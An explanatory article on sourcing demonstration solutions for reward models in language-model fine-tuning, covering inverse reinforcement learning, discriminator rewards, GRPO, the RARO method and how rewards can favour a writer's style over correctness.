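# Choosing Demonstration Data for Training Reward Models in Language Model Fine-Tuning

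## What a reward model is and where its example solutions come from

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model, by making high-scoring answers more likely, and to pick the best of several answers after training. For reasoning tasks, the reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score instead of the next word. It learns what a good answer looks like from worked solutions, which researchers call demonstrations. People or a stronger model can write these, or they can be answers from the language model being trained that have passed a check. The choice of source matters because the reward model can learn to favour the writer's habits as well as good solutions.

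### One problem, two solutions

Much of the research uses school mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. The best-known collection of such problems is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released with solutions written by people. Here is an invented problem in the same style:

> A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 30 rolls in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many rolls does she have left?

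A person might solve it like this:

> 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18 after the morning. Half of 18 is 9, so 18 − 9 = 9 are left. Answer: 9

A language model that has learned to reason at length might write this:

> There are 4 trays with 12 rolls on each, so she starts with 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. She sells 30 in the morning, which leaves 48 − 30 = 18. In the afternoon she sells half of the rest. "The rest" means what remained after the morning, so she sells half of 18 rather than half of 48. That is 9 rolls, which leaves 18 − 9 = 9. As a check, 30 + 9 + 9 = 48, which matches the total. The answer is 9.

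Both solutions are correct and use the same arithmetic. But if every good example in the training data is terse and every bad one is long, a reward model can learn to separate them by length without checking the arithmetic. This is the source shortcut, in which the reward model scores solutions by who wrote them instead of how good they are. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) expect this shortcut whenever all expert solutions count as good and all of the trained model's solutions count as bad.

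An answer check is an automatic test of the final result. For the baker's problem, it compares the last number with 9; for a programming task, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that try the code on known cases. The check takes little compute but does not examine the reasoning. A solver would pass by working out that the baker sold 9 rolls in the afternoon and wrongly giving that as the number left. Cobbe and colleagues warn of such false positives in their training data.

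### How a language model is fine-tuned

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The language model is the policy, which chooses each action. The reward is missing, because adding a token to the text doesn't show how well the policy is doing.

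Fine-tuning is the training that follows a model's first, general training on large amounts of text. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to reproduce demonstrations token by token. For a problem $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, SFT raises the average log-probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to each token of the demonstration:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

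Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. In the baker's problem, the policy is given "4 × 12 =" and training makes "48" more likely, then moves on to the next token. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) explain in *Escaping the Verifier* that the policy always continues from the demonstrator's text in training but from its own text in use. If it writes "4 × 12 = 46", none of the demonstrations it was trained on show how to recover.

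In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own solutions, a reward scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. A common algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of solutions from the policy and gives each one a reward, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate each solution's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the solution's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those of solutions with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update and penalising drift from a fixed reference model.

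Suppose the policy tries the baker's problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, trains a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO estimates this from the group's rewards instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory another copy of the model would take. The reward can come from an answer check or a reward model.

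### Scoring the end or scoring the steps

*VeriGate* (2026) points out that when only the final answer is rewarded, GRPO gives every step of a solution the same advantage. For example, if an attempt correctly reaches 48 and then 18, but miscalculates half of 18 as 8 and ends with the wrong answer of 10 rolls, the update makes the two correct steps less likely along with the incorrect one.

The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) separates outcome supervision, with a reward only at the end, from process supervision, with a reward at each reasoning step. Reward models divide in the same way. An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished solution, while a process reward model scores its steps or tokens. Fanconi and colleagues cover both with one formula:

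$$\text{score of a solution} = \frac{m_1 r_1 + m_2 r_2 + \dots + m_T r_T}{T}$$

The term $r_t$ is the reward model's score for the token at position $t$, given the problem and everything written before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens whose scores count and 0 for the rest. Setting it to 1 only at the last token gives an outcome reward, and setting it to 1 everywhere gives a fully dense process reward. Setting it to 1 at every fifteenth token falls between the two. Dividing by $T$ keeps the scores of long and short solutions comparable.

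Labels for single steps are expensive. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two established ways to get them. In the first, people or strong models annotate each step. In the second, a program has an expert model complete a partial solution many times, then labels its last step by how those completions turn out. The second method takes a lot of computing, and someone who has the expert's solutions but cannot run the expert cannot use it.

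Demonstrations need neither kind of label. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward. Learning from behaviour is much older than language models. Sun and van der Schaar cite ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988. It learned by imitating human drivers because good driving is easier to show than to write down as a formula.

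For language models, the reward model is usually a discriminator, a classifier whose output serves as the reward. It learns to give high scores to positive examples and low scores to negative ones, which are often the policy's own failed attempts. Some methods instead use preference pairs, each consisting of two solutions to the same problem with one marked as preferred, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher.

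A trained reward model is also useful after the policy's training ends. In reranking, or best-of-N, the policy samples N solutions and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues built their reward model, called a verifier, for this purpose and used it to choose among 100 solutions to each test problem.

### Where the example solutions come from

People are the oldest source of example solutions. Cobbe and colleagues asked their problem writers to explain their work as fully as they could but let them keep their own styles. Writing new solutions takes time and money, but people have already written plenty for many tasks. Cai and colleagues mention highly rated answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For one experiment, they took about 40,000 published poems, had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a prompt to fit each, and treated the poem as the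 expert's answer.

A stronger model can produce demonstrations in bulk. Wu and colleagues sampled 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems and collected four solutions to each from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 solve number puzzles and discarded the puzzles it could not solve. Some demonstrations involve both models and people. Fanconi and colleagues, for example, used medical demonstrations that language models wrote and doctors checked. Solutions from a person or another model are outside solutions, since the policy did not write them.

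The third source is the policy itself. It attempts each problem several times, and the attempts that pass an answer check are its own verified solutions. Wu and colleagues add these to the Claude solutions as further expert data. Fanconi and colleagues similarly count an attempt as positive when its final answer matches the one in the outside demonstration for that problem, so they don't need a separate answer key. The policy's own verified solutions require little beyond the sampling, and they read like the rest of its output, so a reward model can't recognize them as good by style alone. However, there are none for problems the policy never solves, which are the problems where it most needs guidance.

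The source of the example solutions also affects distribution shift, the difference between the solutions a reward model was trained on and those it must score. A reward model whose only examples of good work are Claude's solutions must then score the writing of the policy, a much smaller model. Using the policy's own solutions as examples narrows that gap, but it can widen again as the policy's writing changes during training.

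One could also pool the checked outputs of several models. This would show the reward model correct work in several styles, so that it didn't treat one model's habits as signs of quality, but it would require running more models. The experiments here offer little direct evidence on pooling. Wu and colleagues combined one outside model with the policy's own correct solutions, and when they tried a second outside model, DeepSeek-R1, they replaced Claude with it instead of using both.

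### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

For mathematics and programming, a developer can skip the reward model and use the result of the answer check directly as the reward in GRPO. A learned reward may still be useful, because it can score individual steps and rerank answers to new problems whose solutions nobody knows. Wu and colleagues add that developers can combine it with other rewards, such as a penalty for needlessly long reasoning. For these tasks, developers can choose among all the sources of demonstrations.

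Other fields lack such a check. Cai and colleagues give the examples of analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis, where acceptable answers vary widely and the criteria are hard to spell out. These fields do have examples of good work. But without a check, there is no simple way to decide which of the policy's own outputs should count as demonstrations. Comparing final answers doesn't work either, since a poem, for example, has no final answer to compare. The developer therefore has to use outside solutions, despite any shortcuts they make possible.

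### The benchmarks and the models

The experiments draw on a small set of benchmarks:

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students with 30 problems a year, so that one problem is worth more than three percentage points.
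- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, in subjects from mathematics and biology to law and business.
- MedReason pairs medical exam questions with written-out clinical reasoning.
- Countdown, in the version used here, asks for an expression that combines four given whole numbers to make 24.
- DeepMath has about 103,000 varied mathematics problems with known answers.

DeepMath also includes example reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded it, so each demonstration in that experiment is only a reference answer. The usual measure on all of these benchmarks is pass@1, the share of problems the policy solves with a single sampled answer.

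The policies are small open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Most belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and one is Meta's Llama 3.1. They are far behind the best models of late 2026. The Qwen3-4B model that Fanconi and colleagues trained solved fewer than one in twenty AIME problems under every method they tried. Comparing demonstrations requires repeating a training run with one thing changed, which small models make affordable. Small models also have a lot of room to improve, so a choice of demonstrations that helps them may do less for a model that already solves nearly everything in the training set.

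## How example solutions are turned into a reward

Demonstrations come without scores, so to get a reward from them, a developer trains the reward model to score them higher than the policy's solutions to the same problems. The score then measures how much more likely the expert is than the policy to write a given solution, which makes the source shortcut possible.

### Raising the demonstrations and lowering the policy's samples

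The formulas below deal with one problem at a time, so they leave out the problem $x$. Let $p_E(y)$ be the probability that the expert writes solution $y$, $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the policy writes it, and $r_\phi(y)$ the reward model's score for it. The symbols $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the policy and the reward model. Fanconi and colleagues write the goal as a game between the two:

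$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_E}\left[r_\phi(y)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(y)\right]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over solutions from the source in its subscript. Training the reward model widens the gap between the two averages, while training the policy narrows it by making high-scoring solutions more likely. Without the second average, the reward model could meet the objective by giving every solution a very high score. Solving for the reward model and policy at once takes too much computation with language models, so training alternates between them.

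Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2008, derives this contrast from an assumption about the expert. It supposes that the expert's probability of writing a solution grows exponentially with the solution's reward:

$$p_\phi(y)=\frac{\exp(r_\phi(y))}{z},\qquad z=\sum_{y'}\exp(r_\phi(y'))$$

The number $z$, called the partition function, adds up the exponentials for every possible solution so that the probabilities sum to 1. The best reward is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of a demonstration is $r_\phi(y)-\log z$, and Wu and colleagues follow the standard derivation to its gradient, the direction in which to change $\phi$:

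$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{demonstrations}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\phi}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\right]$$

The first term raises the scores of the demonstrations. The second comes from $\log z$ and lowers the score of each solution in proportion to its probability under the current reward.

Suppose a problem had only three possible solutions, with current scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so $z$ is 11.11 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If every demonstration is the solution with score 1, the gradient pushes that score up with a strength of 0.76 (1 minus 0.24). It pushes the top score down with a strength of 0.67 and the bottom score down with only 0.09, so most of the downward push falls on the solution that was wrongly scored highest.

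Cai and colleagues make the slightly different assumption that the expert's probability $p_E(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r_\phi(y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises drift from it. They show that training a policy on the reward with this penalty would produce exactly that distribution. The gradient has the same form, divided by $\beta$. Rearranging the assumption gives $r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\left(p_E(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$ plus a constant, so the reward only has to account for how the expert differs from the reference policy.

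### Replacing the partition function with samples

Nobody can compute $z$ for a language model, because computing it requires a score for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Older methods found the second average by passing forwards and backwards through every state and action, which Wu and colleagues also rule out because there are too many to go through.

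Their way round it, which they take from earlier work in robotics, is to sample solutions from the policy and correct for the fact that they come from the wrong distribution. Each sampled solution gets an importance weight:

$$w(y)=\frac{\exp(r_\phi(y))}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

The second average becomes a weighted average over the policy's samples, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. In the three-solution example, suppose the policy writes the solutions with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Before scaling, their weights are 36.9, 9.1 and 2. The top-scoring solution makes up a fifth of a large sample, and a fifth of 36.9 is 7.39, its exponential from before. The weighted sample therefore reproduces the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without a sum over all possible texts. As the policy learns from the reward, its probabilities move towards these values and the weights become more equal.

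The weights can vary wildly for long solutions because a solution's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences between tokens compound. If two 300-token solutions have the same reward but typical token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the second gets a weight about 850 times as large, and the first has almost no effect on the average.

Cai and colleagues treat the current policy as if it were optimal for the current reward, so they subtract an unweighted average over its samples. This is exact only if the policy is in fact optimal, which alternating updates to the policy and reward model don't guarantee. Wu and colleagues keep the weights but apply them only to the policy's failed attempts, because they count its correct ones as expert data. Their algorithm's update therefore differs from the gradient they derive.

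### Getting the reward from a classifier

A discriminator arrives at a closely related reward by a simpler route. It takes a solution and outputs $D(y)$, the probability that the solution came from the expert. Its training maximises the cross-entropy objective, the usual one for classifiers with two classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_E}\left[\log D(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log(1-D(y))\right]$$

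A single solution contributes $p_E(y)\log D(y)+\pi_\theta(y)\log(1-D(y))$ to this total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives the best possible output:

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+\pi_\theta(y)}$$

The usual reward is the log-odds of this output, which simplifies to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$r(y)=\log D^*(y)-\log(1-D^*(y))=\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

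If the expert is three times as likely as the policy to write a solution, $D^*$ is 0.75 and the reward is $\ln 3$, or +1.10. If both are equally likely to write it, the reward is 0. The developer doesn't need to know either probability, because the log-odds are the network's raw output before the last step converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) derives this reward from the aim of matching the policy's distribution to the expert's. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Training the policy on the log-ratio reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the policy for writing things the expert would rarely write. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises the policy for giving low probability to anything the expert writes. SFT therefore tends to spread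 the policy over everything in the demonstrations, while the log-ratio reward lets it concentrate on a few of the expert's ways of answering.

Their results fit this account. They used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 as demonstrations for two chat tasks. SFT did better than GPT-4 on harmlessness, where good answers take few forms, but worse on helpfulness, where good answers vary more. But the two tasks also used different policies, GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the variety of answers may not be the cause of the difference.

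*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses $\log D$ instead of the log-odds. Both increase with $D$, so they rank solutions in the same order and the choice doesn't affect reranking. It does affect training, because when $D$ goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the log-odds rise from 2.20 to 4.60, while $\log D$ rises only from −0.11 to −0.01. Cai and colleagues use a language model as a critic that reasons about an answer and then labels it "expert" or "policy". In the basic form of their method, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy gets a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert". The critic maximizes its expected reward by choosing the source more likely to have written the answer, so the policy's reward also depends on how $p_E$ compares with $\pi_\theta$.

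### The older methods behind it

The classifier comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this idea to imitating an expert's behaviour. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy directly, without first recovering the expert's reward. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) showed that a sampling-based form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is mathematically equivalent to a GAN if the discriminator also receives the generator's probability for each sample. Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own objective.

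Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, builds that extra input into the discriminator. Written for whole solutions, its form is:

$$D(y)=\frac{\exp(f(y))}{\exp(f(y))+\pi_\theta(y)}$$

Only $f$ is learned. The log-odds are now $f(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y)$, so at the optimum $f$ equals $\log p_E(y)$, a score that no longer depends on the policy.

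Once the policy has learned to write like the expert, an ordinary discriminator can do no better than chance at telling them apart. It outputs 0.5 for every solution, so the log-ratio reward is zero everywhere. The AIRL paper therefore concludes that GAIL does not recover a reward function. Cai and colleagues ran into the same problem when their critic scored one answer at a time. As the policy improved, the critic's accuracy drifted towards chance and training became unstable. Fanconi and colleagues named their method R-AIRL after AIRL, but its discriminator is an ordinary token classifier. A reward from an ordinary discriminator describes the gap between the expert and one particular policy, so it may not be suitable for training another.

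### Why the reward can favour style over correctness

Under the log ratio, a feature of the text raises the reward if it is more common in the expert's solutions than in the policy's, whether or not it makes a solution correct. The size of the increase depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies.

Suppose the experts are right 95% of the time and write in a house style 90% of the time. The policy is right 70% of the time and uses that style in only 5% of its solutions. Suppose also that within each source, style and correctness are independent. The best possible discriminator then gives these rewards:

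| Solution | Share of expert solutions | Share of policy solutions | $D^*$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, house style | 0.855 | 0.035 | 0.96 | +3.20 |
| Wrong, house style | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.75 | +1.10 |
| Right, policy's own style | 0.095 | 0.665 | 0.13 | −1.95 |
| Wrong, policy's own style | 0.005 | 0.285 | 0.02 | −4.04 |

A wrong answer in the house style scores about three points higher than a right answer in the policy's own style. Correctness and style are independent features, so their contributions add. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds 2.10 points, while switching from the policy's style to the house style adds 5.14. This effect, the source shortcut, appears even with a perfect discriminator and experts who are nearly always right.

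A real discriminator may do worse, since style is usually easier to detect than an arithmetic error. With equal numbers of expert and policy solutions, a classifier that used only style would identify the source 92.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one that used only correctness. Adding correctness to style would not change any classifications, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could not tell whether the classifier used correctness at all.

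In GRPO, this can reinforce a wrong solution over correct ones. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem, three correct in its own style and one wrong in the house style. The wrong attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one gets −0.58, so the update makes the wrong solution more likely.

Reranking is less affected. If the policy has a 70% chance of being right on each of 16 independent attempts, at least one is almost certain to be correct, and reranking with a reward for correctness alone would select a correct one. Reranking with the reward in the table selects a correct answer about 87% of the time. It fails when some attempts use the house style and all of those are wrong.

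The shortcut can also disappear as the policy trains. If the policy matched the experts' house style but stayed at 70% correct, a newly trained discriminator could not use style to tell their solutions apart, and the reward would be +0.31 for a right answer and −1.79 for a wrong one. A fixed discriminator would keep rewarding style. Counting the policy's own correct solutions as positive examples would also shrink the reward for style.

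### Evidence for the shortcut

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar call the difference in source "heterogeneity" and warn that verb choices or response formats can dominate what the reward model learns. To avoid this, they take positive examples from the policy after SFT on the demonstrations and negative examples from the same policy before SFT, so both sets come from versions of one model. They compared this with two reward models that used the GPT-4 demonstrations as positives, one with negatives from before SFT and one with negatives from after it. In reranking, their reward model had the highest win rates and scores of the three, measured with separate, publicly available reward models.

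That supports the warning indirectly, because they did not measure how much of each reward came from style. SFT also copies the demonstrator's style, so the remedy reduces the difference in source but does not remove it.

Wiliński and colleagues' reward is easier to inspect, because their discriminator uses only eight named features of an answer: its length, its topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. After SFT, they trained a discriminator once, froze it and used its output as the reward. The weights on length were positive for both audiences, so longer answers tended to score higher.

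During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC, the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random answer from the policy, fell to 0.076, so the policy's answers outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time. When the discriminator was repeatedly retrained on fresh answers, length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54.

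The log-ratio formula alone does not predict this runaway growth, since an expert whose answers average 532 tokens is unlikely to write one of 1,480. But the formula describes a perfect discriminator. A real discriminator learns only from its training examples, so its scores for much longer answers are extrapolations.

Their reranking results show the gap between telling sources apart and judging quality. The candidates came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and the discriminators separated its answers from the demonstrations well, with AUCs of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. But when the discriminators picked the best of 16 candidates, their pick beat a random candidate in only 54.1% of decided comparisons for adults and 62.7% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much. A reward that relies on differences between sources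 would also struggle here, because all 16 candidates come from the same source. These are chat experiments judged by another language model, so they show that the shortcut occurs but not how large it is for mathematics.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same demonstrations and also teaches the policy their style. Because it never scores the policy's own answers, it cannot reward a wrong answer for matching that style, but it also gives no direct signal about which of the policy's attempts are better or where an attempt goes wrong.

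Sun and van der Schaar's 2025 survey uses a 2011 result to describe the drawback of training a policy on expert text. If the policy errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens when it continues the expert's text, the best upper bound on its mistakes when it writes a $T$-token solution itself grows with $T^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake tends to lead to others. If the policy could instead train on its own text, with the expert supplying the right next token each time, the bound would grow with $T\varepsilon$. For 200 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are 40 and 0.2. These are worst cases, and real policies often recover from a mistake.

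An expert can rarely correct every sample. A learned reward can score the policy's own text without an expert, but the reward may be wrong, so the guarantee does not carry over. In the experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, SFT alone beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Training on the learned reward after SFT raised this to 85.8% when the discriminator was kept up to date, but lowered it to 58.1% when the discriminator was frozen. Training the original model on the updated reward without SFT gave 72.1%, so in this experiment the reward worked better as an addition to SFT than as a replacement.

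Another way to get a score from a trained policy is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs and defines the score implicitly through the policy's own probabilities.

### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Even unlimited demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. The simplest reason is that adding the same constant to the score of every solution to a problem multiplies $z$ by a matching factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

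A more serious ambiguity concerns the scores of single steps. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the form of $f$ that AIRL uses for one step from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward itself, $h$ is a shaping term, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor on later rewards (1 means no discount). When $\gamma=1$, the shaping terms cancel over a whole solution except at the start and the end, so they can move credit between steps without changing the total. For the baker's problem in the previous section, one reward model might give 1 point each for reaching 48, 18 and 9, and another might give 0, 0 and 3. Both give the solution a total of 3, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which is right. This is a problem for a process reward model, which has to score each step.

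AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state. For a language model, this condition excludes almost no rewards, because the state contains every token so far, and credit can still move from one position to the next. In practice, the reward model's design and training determine how credit is assigned to tokens, not the demonstrations. Fanconi and colleagues, for example, train their classifier on every token and give each token the label of its whole solution. The score at a token then roughly estimates the odds that a solution beginning this way belongs with the positive examples, which is a reasonable way to assign credit.

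The source shortcut is a form of the same ambiguity. If correctness and style always go together in the examples, a reward for style fits them as well as a reward for correctness, however many examples there are. The developer would need examples where the two differ, such as an incorrect solution in the style of the demonstrations or a correct one in the policy's style.

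## Using solutions from outside experts as the positive examples

Developers need outside solutions when they cannot get good examples from the policy itself, either because they have no way to check its answers or because its answers rarely pass the check. Cai and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that solved 2.0% of Countdown puzzles. If its chance of success were the same on every puzzle, 16 attempts at a puzzle would all fail 72% of the time, leaving no verified solution to use.

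Wu and colleagues collected MATH problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had failed, then trained the model on them using rewards from either an answer check or their reward model. With the answer check, accuracy stayed low for a long time because almost every attempt received no reward. With the reward model, which was trained partly on Claude's solutions, accuracy rose early and ended higher.

### How RARO compares an expert's answer with the policy's

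Cai and colleagues call their method Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), "relativistic" because it judges each answer relative to another. A single language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reads a question, reasons in writing and gives a final answer. As the critic, it reads the question with one answer from the expert and one from the policy, reasons about them and gives one of three verdicts: answer 1, answer 2 or a tie.

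The critic receives only the final answers, without the policy's reasoning. In one Countdown example, the numbers are 20, 45, 10 and 23, the target is 24, and the two answers are (45 − 23) + (20 / 10) and (20 + 45 × 2) − 23. The critic calculates that the first equals 24 and the second 87, so it chooses the first.

The critic's reward depends on whether it finds the expert's answer:

$$R_{\text{critic}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it chooses the expert's answer}\\ \tau_{\text{crit}} & \text{if it declares a tie}\\ 0 & \text{if it chooses the policy's answer}\end{cases}$$

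The policy's reward depends on the same verdict:

$$R_{\text{policy}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the critic chooses the policy's answer}\\ \tau_{\text{pol}} & \text{if the critic declares a tie}\\ 0 & \text{if the critic chooses the expert's answer}\end{cases}$$

The developer sets the two tie rewards in advance. For Countdown and DeepMath, $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ was 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ was 0.6. A critic that is 80% sure which answer is the expert's has an expected reward of 0.8 for choosing it, so it does better to choose than to declare a tie. If it cannot tell the answers apart, it does better to declare a tie, which earns 0.55, than to guess, which earns 0.5 on average.

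The tie option matters most once the policy is good. Suppose all 16 of its attempts at a puzzle are correct. A critic without a tie option would have to choose at random, so about half the attempts would earn 1 and the rest 0, and GRPO would reinforce those that earned 1. If the critic labels all 16 as ties, every attempt earns 0.6 and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged. If one attempt is wrong and the critic identifies it, that attempt earns 0 and becomes less likely. Removing the tie option, or any other main component of RARO, lowered accuracy on DeepMath.

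Each training step updates the shared model as both policy and critic. The two roles had equal weight on Countdown, but the critic had eight times the policy's weight on DeepMath. Sharing one model reduces the compute needed. A step took 15% longer than in ordinary training with an answer check on Countdown, and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic must learn to judge answers before its feedback helps much.

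### What RARO achieved

The table gives Cai and colleagues' main results as percentages. The poetry figures are win rates against the published poem for the same prompt, as judged by GPT-5.

| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | GRPO with an answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
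| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | no check exists |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from the answer check. On DeepMath, it achieved between 55% and 60%, depending on model size, probably because checking a Countdown answer takes only arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. The critic is no better at mathematics than the policy, since they are the same model.

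SFT is a weak baseline here because the demonstrations contain final answers without reasoning, which teaches the policy to answer straight away. Its Countdown accuracy was 40.7% regardless of the token budget. RARO's was lower with 256 tokens, at 33.1%, but rose to 61.3% with 4,096, as the policy used the extra tokens to try combinations and discard the ones that failed. A fairer comparison is with a reinforcement learning method that also needs no verifier and lets the policy reason. It rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the policy. This method reached 49.3% on DeepMath with a 7B model, 8.2 points below RARO, and only 2.2% on Countdown.

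On DeepMath, RARO also has nearly the same information as the answer check. The "expert answer" is the reference answer that a check would compare against. RARO lacks the rule for comparing the two answers, and the critic isn't told which one is the reference. DeepMath therefore shows how well a critic can replace that rule when problems have one right answer.

Poetry is closer to the intended use, but the evidence there is weaker. GPT-5 wrote the prompts from the published poems and also judged the results on 256 test prompts. The rise from 5.9% to 25.0% is far too large to be chance, but it reflects GPT-5's taste, which might differ from a human reader's.

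### Full solutions from Claude as demonstrations

Wu and colleagues trained a process reward model on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet solutions described earlier, with the reasoning kept in. The policy's reward combined that model's scores with an answer check, which had 20 times the weight of the learned scores for Qwen2.5-3B and 10 times for Qwen3-4B. So their experiment tests whether outside solutions add anything when an answer check is already available.

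Their baseline that used only the check was trained with RLOO, an algorithm close to GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the policy's other attempts at the same problem. The table gives average pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, programming | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
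| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Imitation of Claude (SFT) | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| SFT, then answer check | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Answer check only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Answer check and learned reward | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Imitating Claude's solutions made both models worse than they were before training. When imitation came first, the answer check led to lower averages than it did without imitation. Using the same solutions to train a reward model was associated with higher averages in all four columns.

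The 3B model's mathematics gain is only 1.8 points in the paper's table, although the text gives it as 2.8. The paper's comparison of training algorithms lists lower scores for the same baseline, averaging 30.7, which would account for the larger figure. The baseline solved one of the 30 AIME problems and the full method solved three, and those two extra problems contribute 1.3 of the 1.8 points. The baseline scored 1.2 points higher on MATH-500. The 4B model's gain of 3.2 points is spread more widely, and the programming gains of about four points are easier to believe.

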